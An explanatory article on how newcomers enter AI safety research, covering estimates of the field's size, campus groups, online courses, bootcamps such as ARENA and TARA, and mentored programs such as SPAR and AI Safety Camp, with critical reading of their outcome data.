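# How people enter AI safety and existential-risk research: training programs, career routes and early-career researchers

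## The field, its size and the steps by which people enter it

AI safety is technical and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. It overlaps with existential-risk research, a broader and older field that studies threats such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI, which could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. Few universities offer a degree in either. Most newcomers learn through courses, volunteer projects and paid placements, mostly run by nonprofits, and nearly all of this system has developed since 2018. People in the field call the sequence of stages a pipeline. They use the term "field-building" for the work of creating that pipeline and for other efforts to enlarge or improve the field.

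The technical research listed in 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* includes training methods that make models follow written rules, tests for dangerous abilities (evaluations), attempts to work out how a neural network reaches its decisions (interpretability), and monitoring that would catch a misbehaving model. Governance researchers work on safety standards, audits, liability law, access to computing hardware and international agreements. 80,000 Hours is a career-advice nonprofit that came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The movement supplied many of the field's early organisers and much of its money.

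Stephen McAleese, who has twice tried to count the people working in AI safety, listed 70 technical organisations in 2025. Adding up his entries by type of employer gives about 130 people in university groups, 90 at the large AI companies and 50 at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Most of the other 350 or so work at nonprofits and start-ups. Governments employ a larger share of the people working on policy, where his largest entry is the European AI Office, with 50.

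### How organised entry began

In 2018, AI safety barely had the career route that chemistry has, in which people take a degree, find a supervisor and apply for posts that exist in every large university. Only 13 of McAleese's 70 technical entries date from 2018 or earlier. Seven of those are university groups, some with little more than one professor and a few students. People entered the field informally, by reading online, attending workshops and making themselves known to a few institutes such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

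Funding arrived a little before training programs did. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the foundation Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI in 2017. Two smaller grantmakers also started that year, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which received money from the investor Jaan Tallinn. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) thinks it likely that well over half of the field's philanthropic money still comes from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

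A group of volunteers ran the first AI Safety Camp over ten days in April 2018, in Las Palmas on Gran Canaria. According to the summary sheet, *AISC 1*, 31 people applied, the organisers accepted 27, and 20 came and split into five research teams. The camp cost 579 euros per person. In the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a past participant explained that the format was an attempt to do without established mentors, because the shortage of them was one of the main bottlenecks in training. The best short explanation for how people came to enter the field is probably that there were too few experienced researchers to take on apprentices one at a time.

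The camp still runs and has grown. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* records that the tenth edition ran from January to April 2025. For the eleventh, the organisers sought money to support more than 150 people on 40 projects, in *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*. Under an earlier appeal, *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, a staff member at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wrote that the sixth camp had brought them into the field and that no other formal program they knew of could have done the same. This is the right kind of evidence because it addresses what would have happened without the camp, but one person's account can't show how the camp affects the average participant.

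MATS, a program that places newcomers with experienced researchers full-time, started in 2021. The same year, an effective altruism group in Cambridge, England, started an online seminar on the safety of advanced AI and took 168 people through it. The field then grew quickly, and more than three-quarters of the technical entries on McAleese's list date from 2021 or later.

### Counting the people

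McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, put the field at about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in non-technical work. He counted machine-learning and conceptual work aimed directly at safety as technical, and governance, policy and work about the field itself as non-technical. Other estimates from that year were similar in size but very uncertain. 80,000 Hours estimated 300 people, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500.

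When McAleese repeated the count in 2025, he got about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents, or 1,100 in all. Two slightly different versions of the count are in circulation. One has 489 people at 45 non-technical organisations and a technical total of 620. The other has 500 people at 49 non-technical organisations and a technical total of 604.

He searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn presence and publications, and guessed how many people there worked on safety. An exponential curve fitted the technical side best, with growth of 24% a year in organisations and 21% a year in people. At that rate, the number of people doubles in a little over three and a half years. A straight line fitted the non-technical side well, though growth sped up around 2023. In one version of the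 count, non-technical growth is roughly 30% a year.

The growth rates are less reliable than the totals. McAleese assumed that every organisation had its present staff from the day it was founded, so his data give Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in both 2010 and 2025. He has conceded that this makes the early years too high, which means that it understates growth. The jump from 400 to 1,100 overstates growth, because the second list is longer and includes groups that already existed in 2022 but were not on the first. Counting back from the 2025 list gives roughly 400 technical people for 2022, whereas McAleese's estimate at the time was 300. Technical research therefore grew by about half or doubled in three years, depending on which 2022 figure is used.

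His count also misses people. One academic reader pointed out that it covers only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It leaves out university researchers who work on safety under another label, as well as many Chinese institutes. The same reader put his own group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at about 18 technical people, not the 10 on the list. Some entries are too high, and a member of a Cambridge institute listed at 25 people guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. But most of the corrections would raise the total. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the current total might be 50 to 100% too low. 80,000 Hours cites the total of 1,100 but says it may be an undercount, and estimates instead that "a few thousand" people work on major risks from AI.

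There seems to be no reliable count of the field for 2026. That April, Żurek gathered every post on hiring and training she could find, and she listed such a count among the things somebody ought to publish. The business-intelligence firm Glass.ai made a partial count for a column by Parmy Olson of Bloomberg, which Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 people in safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Three of the companies said the figure was too low but declined to supply another.

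Glass.ai counted 119 of those people at Anthropic, while McAleese had counted 40 there a few months earlier. Anthropic was growing fast, but much of the gap must come from definitions, which affect any estimate of the field's size. Glass.ai used a broad definition that included people working on information security and users' mental health, temporary fellows, and even outsiders paid to report bugs.

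Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's count of everyone in the field. This is one person's estimate with no breakdown by program, and she says she had been around AI safety for four months when she made it. It may also include short and remote programs that a stricter definition of a fellowship would leave out.

Even so, far more people finish fellowships than there are new jobs to take, whether the technical field has 620 people or 3,000. At 21% annual growth, a field of 620 adds about 130 jobs a year and a field of 3,000 adds 630, plus any that open when people leave. Some fellows go on to another fellowship and are counted twice. Others return to a degree, do safety work in jobs that no one has counted, or leave. Żurek's number is therefore not a forecast of how fast the field will grow.

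### The stages and the arithmetic between them

The usual order for a technical researcher looks like this. The lengths are rough.

| Stage | What the newcomer does | Typical length | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Meets the argument through a friend, a podcast, a book or a student group | Hours to months | A university AI safety group |
| Introductory course | Reads and discusses the main problems with others | A few days to two months | BlueDot Impact's online courses |
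| Skills training | Learns to build AI models and run experiments on them | About a month, full-time | ARENA, a programming bootcamp |
| First project | Tries a research question in a small team, part-time | About three months | AI Safety Camp |
| Full-time fellowship | Does paid research under a mentor | Three to six months | MATS, Astra |
| Job | Works in the field for a salary | Open-ended | Researcher at Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute |

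A first project at the camp lasts three months but takes teams only about a hundred hours, according to *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*. Policy has similar later stages, in which fellowships place people in think tanks and government offices. Żurek found roughly 15 to 20 of these fellowships and guessed that several hundred people complete them each year.

The steps between first contact and a job add up to roughly seven months to a year of activity, some of it part-time, but the process takes longer in practice. Larkin (2026) notes in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* that programs recruit once or twice a year and have short application windows, so a person who misses one may wait months for the next.

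What comes out at the far end depends on the conversion rate at each step, meaning the share of people at one stage who reach the next. The rates multiply. If N people make first contact and r₁ to r₅ are the five rates, then

jobs = N × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅

In a hypothetical example, a thousand students hear a talk and 30% of them (300) take an introductory course. Of these, 20% (60) go on to skills training, half of those (30) do a project, a fifth of those (6) win a fellowship, and half of the fellows (3) get a job. Only 0.3% of the original students get a job, although no single step loses more than 80% of the people who reach it.

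Because the rates multiply, raising any one of them by half raises the number of jobs by half. Getting 45% of the students to take the course or 30% of the project participants into fellowships would each give an average of 4.5 jobs instead of 3. But the first change requires 150 more course places, 30 more training places, 15 more project places and 3 more fellowships, while the second requires only the 3 fellowships.

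The formula treats the rates as independent, but limited places can link them. If the fellowship has only six places, a larger audience at the first talk produces more applicants and a lower r₄, but still only three jobs. A later stage can also have places left over because it lacks suitable people. Żurek reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they have capacity for, so the limit is sometimes how many applicants meet the standard, or how well the selectors can identify them. A conversion rate also doesn't measure counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. One of the three people who found jobs might have found the same job without taking any course.

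Careers are also much less orderly than the table. A doctoral student in machine learning may go straight to a company's safety team. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker whom Żurek quotes, got his first full-time AI safety job at Coefficient Giving straight after graduate school. Żurek organised an effective altruism community before joining Astra's six-month track for field-builders. She thinks personal connections are the most promising way in for generalists, who do operations and other non-research work, because most fellowships select for research skills. Larkin's map also includes routes for established professionals, such as a paid residency at Anthropic for senior technical leaders, lasting six weeks to six months, and a fellowship for experienced security specialists. Conversion rates calculated from course participants leave out all of these entrants.

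## Student groups and introductory courses

In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name in their own words the four influences that had mattered most to their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named the Effective Altruism Global conferences or their regional versions, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by one of the foundation's grantmakers. Writers came next, with 11% naming Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and 4 or 5% naming each of the philosophers William MacAskill, Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord.

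This survey is probably the best data on how people enter the field, but it has major limitations. The foundation found some respondents through the same organisations that recruit people, and respondents knew that a major funder of those organisations was running the survey. The answers mostly describe 2020 to 2022, when more people entered through effective altruism than do now. The foundation acknowledges all of this. A bigger problem is that the survey mostly reached people who had stayed in the field. Eighty-two of them credited a university group, but nobody knows how many students attended such groups and then did something else.

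Most people seem to come across AI safety several times before they act on it. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, read online fan fiction at 14 that led him to effective altruism. He went to a summer camp at 17 or 18 and later made friends in Cambridge's effective altruism group, but still expected to work in finance. A careers call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to try AI safety before he was sure of it, and put him in touch with people who worked in the field. Marius Hobbhahn was given Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015, and founded Apollo Research about eight years later.

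Some people enter the field faster through retreats. Max Nadeau, who now makes grants for technical research, planned a three-day trip to California but stayed six weeks after someone he met at a workshop offered him a job teaching at a bootcamp. Funders have paid for many such events. Open Philanthropy's *Global Challenges Project general support 2024* records a grant of $441,000 for student workshops on the risks of AI and biotechnology.

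### One campus group's year

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, a student group, has 50 to 100 active members. Khire, yix and colleagues, who help run it, described its academic year in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*.

Organisers start the year by putting up posters, getting onto mailing lists and speaking at club fairs. They worry about typos and late food because they are competing with prestigious employers for the same students. One group also once ran a track at its university's AI hackathon, and about half of the track's entrants later took the introductory course or became engaged members, according to the organisers' account of 2024-25, *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*.

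Students then apply for the course, which meets weekly for discussion. The group calls it an "intro fellowship", but it has little in common with the paid fellowships that come later.

| Term and track | Applied | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, technical | 150 | about 58 | 39% |
| Autumn, policy | 94 | about 22 | 23% |
| Spring, technical | 88 | 68 | 77% |
| Spring, policy | 27 | 21 | 78% |

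Applicants were much less likely to get in in the autumn because the group had too few places, and the organisers think they turned away several very good people. Of the roughly 169 people accepted, 70 were undergraduates, 72 were graduate students and 27 were not students.

In 2024-25, groups of six to eight met for 90 minutes a week for six weeks, using a shortened version of BlueDot Impact's syllabus. In 2025-26, the technical groups lost half their members by the end and the policy groups lost 15%. If those rates hold for everyone accepted, about 100 people finished. Many of the others stopped doing the reading or attending. Khire and colleagues now advise starting a technical group with 10 to 12 people so that it shrinks to five or six, the best size for discussion. They may also have people read during the sessions.

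During the course, the organisers look for the few people they most want to keep. These are people who have done impressive work in their own field, are reliable, think clearly about strategy and will change plans when the evidence changes. The organisers spend most of their spare time on them, talking to them one to one, taking them to conferences, recommending them for research projects and pushing them to apply to outside programs. The leaders hold about four one-to-one meetings a week with newcomers. People who want to help run the group do a two-week trial and then meet an experienced organiser every week or two.

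One recruit, Parv Mahajan, went to dinner with an organiser and was helping to run the group within about a week. He later did the Astra fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own.

The organisers report that more than 15 members have gone into paid fellowships or full-time roles since their previous update, and they call the year an outlier. This count combines jobs with research places that last a few months, and the organisers don't say how many there were of each. The destinations they list include MATS, Astra, METR, Anthropic's fellowship, Meta's alignment team, the Georgia House of Representatives and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. They also list grants from Coefficient Giving and many places on SPAR, a mentored research program.

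Some of the 15 had joined in earlier years, so the 9% obtained by dividing 15 by 169 is not the share of those accepted who found a place. Mahajan, for example, was already an organiser in 2024-25 and helped write that year's account. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* gives more useful figures. It estimates that fewer than 20% of participants become engaged members, and that over 90% of the organisers and engaged members once took the course.

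Khire and colleagues give most of the credit to concentrating on exceptional people, then to one-to-one meetings, then to looking professional. They may be right, but their evidence is three success stories that began with a conversation. At four meetings a week, there must have been roughly a hundred other conversations that year, which nobody has written up. The organisers also say that almost everyone who went on to a competitive fellowship had shown an early interest in AI safety. This could mean that the group is good at spotting people, or that those people would have entered the field anyway. At least one former member disagrees with the second explanation. In a comment on the retrospective, this person, who now works on AI safety full-time, credits the group with a substantial part in introducing them to the subject.

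The group has had much less success with people who finish the course but do not become organisers. Most are not yet good enough for a program like MATS, and few professors at the university work on AI safety. The organisers set up and mentored six research projects themselves, but expect only two to produce something publishable. They also asked people to read through SPAR's project list, pick mentors and try a short piece of research, but nobody carried on with a project. They have closed their self-study groups for programming skills. Those groups had looked promising in 2025, when most of the first eight members planned to become full-time safety researchers. About 40 people eventually took part, and two still work with the group.

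### BlueDot Impact's courses

People without a campus group can take a course online. BlueDot Impact, the main provider, grew out of the Cambridge seminar of 2021. Its original course covered AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*, participants spent two or three hours a week on reading and exercises, then two hours on a video call with a facilitator and about five others. After eight weeks, they had four weeks for their own project.

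The courses are now shorter. BlueDot Impact offers them for free, and each takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. Most people begin with a general course on AI strategy and then choose technical safety, governance or biosecurity. In 2022 BlueDot struggled to find enough facilitators and messaged people it knew at the last minute. It has since hired half-time and full-time staff who lead 5 to 10 groups each. Candidates run a mock discussion as a trial before they are hired.

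BlueDot keeps a larger share of its participants than Georgia Tech's technical groups do. In the round that began in June 2024, 67% of BlueDot's participants attended the eighth session and half completed a project (Jones, 2024, *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*). The comparison is rough, partly because BlueDot moves people out of groups with poor attendance.

BlueDot Impact has grown very fast. Its *About us* page lists 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and more than 10,000 by 2026. It has raised $71 million, including a three-year grant of $25.6 million that Good Ventures lists as recommended by Open Philanthropy. Employers appear to value the courses. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, which reports how 38 leaders of AI safety organisations think people should prepare for a job, BlueDot's courses come first in the list of programs mentioned more than once.

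BlueDot's best-known result is that 37% of its 2022 participants were working full-time in AI safety two years later. The figure comes from BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*. BlueDot had 450 applicants that year and made 342 offers, at a cost of about £440 per student. From the application forms, staff judged that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. In 2024 they searched for each person online, sent out a survey, and concluded that 123 now did so more or less full-time. (123 out of 342 is 36%, so the usual figure is slightly too high.)

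The 342 are people who received an offer. BlueDot kept poor attendance records in 2022 and could only guess how many of them did the course properly. Staff also decided what counted as AI safety work, and the total looks high because one year's intake would make up about a ninth of McAleese's 2025 count of the whole field. BlueDot probably used a broader definition than he did, though the course may have supplied a remarkable share of the field.

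BlueDot also tried to estimate what would have happened without the course, which is harder to measure. Of the 105 people who had moved into the field, 85 had already written on their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot argues that the course got them there sooner and made them better at the job, but doesn't estimate how much sooner. The other 20 had other careers in mind or no plans at all. BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field otherwise, but its conclusion counts all 20. Even with that generous count, the course changed the careers of about 6% of the people who received an offer, which is still a good return on a cheap part-time course.

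A comparison group would help. BlueDot turned down 108 applicants in 2022 and could have looked them up on LinkedIn in the same way. They were presumably weaker candidates, so the comparison would have overstated the course's effect, but if a quarter of them had also entered the field, the 37% for participants would be much less impressive. The only outside check is Coefficient Giving's survey, in which five of 329 respondents named the online course among their top four influences. The survey was probably too early to fairly reflect the 2022 participants' careers, and it doesn't count the course's influence through campus groups that borrowed its syllabus.

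BlueDot now advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of finishing a course. It does not define an impactful role or explain how it calculated the figure. Applied to all 10,000 people it has trained, that rate would mean 2,500 placements, but BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* says only that hundreds of them now work on making AI go well. The 25% may describe a smaller, recent group who completed a course. Until BlueDot publishes its method, the 2022 figures are better evidence.

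BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* says the whole field needs to grow from about 2,000 people today to 100,000 by 2030. BlueDot does not promise there to train them all, though people sometimes credit it with a plan to do so. To reach that size, the field would have to more than double every year, which is far faster than the growth McAleese found.

### Who supports the campus groups

Open Philanthropy used to pay student organisers directly. In July 2025 it handed most of its funding for AI safety groups to Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, as Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. The foundation had been looking to pass on its small grant programs for some time but, as it explained in *Open Philanthropy is passing AI safety university group*, had lacked a clear candidate.

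Kairos's Pathfinder program pairs each organiser with someone who has run a group before. It also provides workshops on publicity and teaching, a library of advice, and funding for expenses such as speakers, computing time and pizza. According to Kairos, an earlier version, which offered mentoring but no funding, supported organisers at more than 35 universities. One organiser in Brazil wrote in a testimonial on Kairos's website that their group would probably not exist without the program. Kairos chose which testimonials to publish, so they are not evidence of how often this happens.

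Pathfinder helps students who already want to run a group, but it does little for universities where nobody has thought of starting one. According to *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026), only 37 of the top 100 American universities have an AI safety group. A founder has to learn about AI safety without a campus group, find out that support exists, and be willing to become "the AI safety person" in public, usually alone. Students who could do all this tend to be busy with something else. Chin and Rodskog, who both founded groups, have started a project with Kairos to find such students online, call them, and help them plan a group and apply to Pathfinder.

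### Where people drop out

Student groups lose their leaders to graduation every few years. At Harvard, Gabriel Wu took over the AI safety group when its previous leaders left. Georgia Tech pairs new organisers with experienced ones, which should make succession easier. There seems to be no count of how many groups have closed. An old list of universities where Open Philanthropy had funded student organisers includes Vanderbilt, Williams College and the University of Southern California, and Chin and Rodskog list all three as having no AI safety group in 2026. Their groups may have closed, but some of the earlier money may have gone to effective altruism groups instead.

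Technical language also puts off some newcomers. Several of Georgia Tech's invited speakers explained their own research papers, and the organisers admit that audiences found the talks narrow and hard to follow. They now want speakers who explain why AI safety matters, and they are shifting the introductory course toward that question too. Online forums can be even harder for newcomers to follow, since regular users write for each other.

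Many interested people never hear what to do next. A video or book can leave someone worried about AI without mentioning a course, and applicants often hear nothing more after a rejection. One mid-career grantmaker had been vaguely aware of AI safety for years, but took it seriously only after seeing a job at Coefficient Giving advertised on LinkedIn. The rejection came with detailed feedback but no suggestions for further study. An old classmate who worked there provided some, and the grantmaker went on to take a BlueDot course, which they say would probably not have happened without the classmate. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes a shared directory with which Kairos is trying to fix part of the problem. Programs would pool information about applicants who agree to it, which would help employers find people whom another program had turned down.

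Mid-career people have fewer introductory routes into the field than students do. They are less likely to see a campus poster or have a free evening for a reading group, and they have more to lose by changing jobs. Even so, Georgia Tech's course drew 73 applications from non-students, 67 of them in the autumn. BlueDot's part-time format suits mid-career people better, and the organization now offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave a job to enter the field.

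### The objection to recruiting students

Some people worry about recruiting at elite universities for a different reason. The students are often 18 to 20, and a group that offers them friends, free travel, flattering attention and the prospect of a salary, along with an argument that the world may be in danger, pushes them strongly toward joining. Those who later have doubts may find that leaving the cause also means losing their friends and their income.

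Some of the field's own success stories lend support to this. Aric Floyd, who presents videos for 80,000 Hours, called the amount spent per person at a 2022 workshop on AI risk "kind of absurd". He took it as a sign that the subject was worth his time, and left convinced that he should do something about it with his life. Hobbhahn said that once he had a personal grant "there was no excuse anymore". Adam Kaufman, now at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, made most of his close friends at college through Harvard's AI safety group. None of the three presents this as a complaint, and Kaufman thinks he would have been more depressed and confused without the group. But the grantmaker who collected their accounts was looking for people doing valuable work, so would not have found anyone who regretted joining.

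Funding is also concentrated. Coefficient Giving's team for this kind of work granted over $150 million in 2025, and has funded university groups, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and MATS. A student can go from a first talk to a full-time fellowship through programs funded by the same foundation, which makes it harder to find advice from someone with no stake in what the student decides.

The belief that very powerful AI is only a few years away, known as having short timelines, adds to the pressure. In a comment on *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, an organiser at the University of Chicago mentioned three students there who had dropped out, and thought that the students most serious about having an impact soon tend to do so. The organiser has longer timelines than most organisers, and prefers to give first-year students some research experience while they stay at university.

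In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one reader said that dozens of people they had met seemed to feel pressured into AI work regardless of their skills or interests, and asked why somebody with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch. Organisers have answered parts of this objection. One commenter replied that the field needs many kinds of people and that talented ones often stay out because they underrate themselves. The same commenter said that Kairos had worded its decision emails to nudge people towards other careers that looked like a better fit, while encouraging applicants who might read too much into a rejection. Another commenter compared the situation to an emergency, in which many people, though not all, should drop what they are doing.

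The claim that there is an emergency is the weakest reply, because new students are still trying to decide whether there is one. A better reply is that these students already face pressure from other recruiters. Nanda nearly accepted a full-time offer from Jane Street, a trading firm, and banks and technology companies have far more to spend on recruitment than a student club. But banks don't usually tell recruits that the future of humanity may depend on their choice. Kairos has at least tightened the handling of money. Groups without their own legal entity now get a card with a spending limit instead of payments into organisers' bank accounts, and Pathfinder mentions personal stipends only for graduate students.

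## Bootcamps and part-time first research projects

Someone who finishes an introductory course can usually explain why advanced AI might be dangerous, but may never have trained a model or run an experiment on one. Fellowships such as MATS expect applicants to have some of these skills already. Bootcamps teach these skills through intensive programming exercises. In part-time research programs, newcomers learn by working on a small project with a more experienced person.

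### What a bootcamp teaches

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time bootcamp in London that lasts up to five weeks. According to Larkin, it pays for travel, accommodation and meals, and anyone can download its curriculum for free. Its eighth round ran in May and June 2026.

The first week is optional and covers neural networks, which learn by adjusting many internal values, called weights, to improve their outputs. Participants practise with PyTorch, a standard library for building these networks, and study backpropagation, which calculates how each weight should change to reduce an error. They also spend a day building GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch.

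In the second week, participants study transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, and repeat experiments from well-known interpretability papers. In one experiment, a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Participants trace which parts of the network pick out the right name.

The third week covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Participants implement two standard algorithms, then use one to train a language model to give answers that people prefer. In the fourth week, on evaluations, participants choose a dangerous behaviour to test for, get a language model to write test questions, and build an agent, a model that can use tools and take many steps towards a goal. The last week combines a short project with careers advice.

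Most days start with a lecture. Participants then work through exercises in pairs and call over a teaching assistant when they get stuck. Each evening they fill in a two-minute form, which an algorithm uses to pair people who work well together. Around ten of the 26 people who finished the eighth round criticised the lectures, mostly for going too fast. Some got only about halfway through the interpretability material.

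ARENA asked participants to rate their skills out of 10 before and after the bootcamp, and to estimate how long they would have needed to reach the same level alone.

| Topic (one week each) | Average rating before | Average rating after | Estimated weeks to learn it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
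| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

These ratings measure confidence, not skill. A significant minority of participants said afterwards that they had underestimated themselves at the start, which would make the gains look too large. The ratings are also a poor guide to what the bootcamp adds. Confidence rose most in evaluations, but participants thought they could have learned that material almost as quickly on their own, and only one of the 26 chose it as their favourite week. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, and a similar test at the end would be much better evidence of what participants had learned.

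Participants estimated that four weeks of teaching replaced almost ten weeks of studying on their own. One thought the speed mattered less than the structure and motivation, without which they might not have studied the material at all.

ARENA has little evidence so far that this round of the bootcamp led to jobs, although it describes the group's career outcomes as an "exceptional return". It reports that six of the 26 had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up when they finished. All six had received their offers before the bootcamp started, so it can't have got them hired, though it may have made them better at those jobs. Another six were applying for specific jobs, and two of those applications came about because the applicants were at the bootcamp. Those two applications are the only career results from the round that ARENA can plausibly claim to have caused so far.

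Shorter bootcamps suit people who can't get away for a month. ML4Good (2026) advertised four residential camps in Britain and France for September and October 2026, each lasting eight days and taking about 20 people. Teaching, food and accommodation are free, though most participants pay for their own travel. Two camps are technical, and the other two cover governance and strategy for people who want to work in policy, operations, media or field-building. ML4Good also ran camps in Canada and South Africa earlier that year.

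Eight days is too short to cover anything like ARENA's curriculum, but some people attend for other reasons. *Experience report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon* is by a project manager with no background in machine learning, who had learned about AI safety from books, articles and podcasts. They applied partly to find out whether the arguments still held up in conversation with people who took them seriously. Participants can find that out in a week, and they lose very little if they decide against the field.

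Oxford's student-oriented bootcamp is between the two in length. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* describes a two-week bootcamp in summer 2025 where participants built the smallest version of GPT-2 and reproduced important papers.

### ARENA on Saturdays

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) taught part of ARENA's curriculum to people in Sydney and Melbourne while they continued their jobs or degrees. Participants met on 14 Saturdays between March and May 2025, from 9:30 to 5:00. Each session began with an hour-long lecture, after which they worked on exercises in pairs with help from a remote teaching assistant. They also studied for about three and a half hours during the week.

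Each Saturday covered roughly one day of the ARENA curriculum. The whole curriculum would have taken 25 weeks, so the organisers left out reinforcement learning. They spent three weeks on the foundations, five on transformers and interpretability, three on evaluations and three on a project. Participants changed partners every week. The organisers hoped this would help people learn from each other, but some participants felt that differences in skill held them back.

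Forty-six people applied to TARA, and the organisers chose 21 from their written applications, without interviews. Each paid a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and got 165 back if they attended at least ten sessions and completed a project. Nineteen did so, which is a high completion rate for a part-time program and far above BlueDot's rate of about half. TARA selected its participants, met in person and required a deposit, and it is hard to tell which of these mattered most.

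The program cost A$18,880, or A$899 per participant. Each extra student would have cost A$382 until the group needed a second teaching assistant. Costs were low because volunteers ran the program and local organisations lent the rooms. The organisers expect later rounds to cost more, since they would have to pay people for some of the volunteers' work.

Asked whether they would recommend TARA, participants gave it an average of 9.43 out of 10, and 15 of the 19 who finished said they felt more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety. One felt less motivated, mainly because the material was so difficult. The organisers also observed what participants did, as well as how they rated the program. Nineteen finished, one accepted a place on a research program, three found part-time jobs in AI safety, and one was turning a project into a paper on removing bioweapons knowledge from language models.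 The organisers say the three jobs came directly from experience gained on the projects. This is a good early result for a cheap program, but four people moving into jobs or a research program are too few to predict what the next group would do.

The 19 finishers estimated, on average, that they had a 42% chance of completing the ARENA curriculum alone. If those estimates are right, about eight of them would have finished it without TARA. The estimates are probably optimistic, given that Georgia Tech gave up on its self-study groups. TARA's organisers also say that their format keeps at least 70% of the quality of existing programs. They may be right, but nobody has given TARA participants and participants in those programs the same test.

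### From a proposal to a write-up

The largest program for first projects is SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which student groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford started together. It matches newcomers with mentors for three months of part-time online research. It doesn't require research experience, and many mentees have none.

A project in SPAR's spring 2026 round started with a proposal from a mentor in November 2025. In *Apps now open for Spring 2026*, SPAR asks for mentors at about the level of a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS participant, who can give 2 to 10 hours a week. A proposal has to address catastrophic risks from AI but can be modest. Examples on an older SPAR site include repeating the experiments in a safety paper, building a filter for a chatbot's outputs and reviewing methods of risk assessment.

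SPAR approved more than 130 projects for that round. About 58 were on alignment, evaluations and ways of controlling untrustworthy models, 45 on policy, 21 on security, 18 on interpretability and 11 on biosecurity, with some projects counted in more than one area. Applicants had four weeks to choose projects and apply. Mentors then picked their own teams and could decide not to take anyone.

Research ran from mid-February to mid-May. Mentees worked 5 to 20 hours a week with regular feedback from their mentor, and teams could apply for up to $30,000 for expenses such as computing. At the end, SPAR holds an online Demo Day, where teams present posters or short talks to people from organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. Topaz, Baron and Covarrubias (2025) advertised more than 90 projects for the previous round's event in *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13*. Many teams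 continue working after Demo Day to finish a paper.

SPAR has grown quickly. SPAR (2025) expected just over 200 mentees that autumn. A later job advertisement from Kairos, which now runs the program, lists more than 400 mentees, 130 mentors and 2,000 applicants per round. More recently, Kairos said it expected to accept well over 500 mentees in its next intake.

Anyone can apply to supervise a project at AI Safety Camp as a "research lead", and the organisers don't expect leads to be established researchers. They ask for a written project plan, help to improve it where necessary, and talk to leads about how the project could reduce the risk from AI. Would-be participants read the plans and apply to join a team. The lead must work on the project with the team, instead of only giving advice. The ninth camp, in early 2024, had 130 participants working on 26 projects, on subjects from the mathematical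 theory of agents to copyright lawsuits against AI companies.

In the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, one of the organisers argued that leading a single well-planned project is much easier than being a general mentor, so people with less experience can do it. The organiser also defended the camp's low bar for admission, saying that MATS tries to find the best people and give them the best mentors, but no selection process is perfect, and some people have gone from the camp to MATS. This is a convincing argument for having at least one program with a low bar, but it doesn't show whether the projects are good. A grant evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund wrote in the same discussion that they had recommended against funding an earlier camp because they were unexcited by almost all of its research leads and directions.

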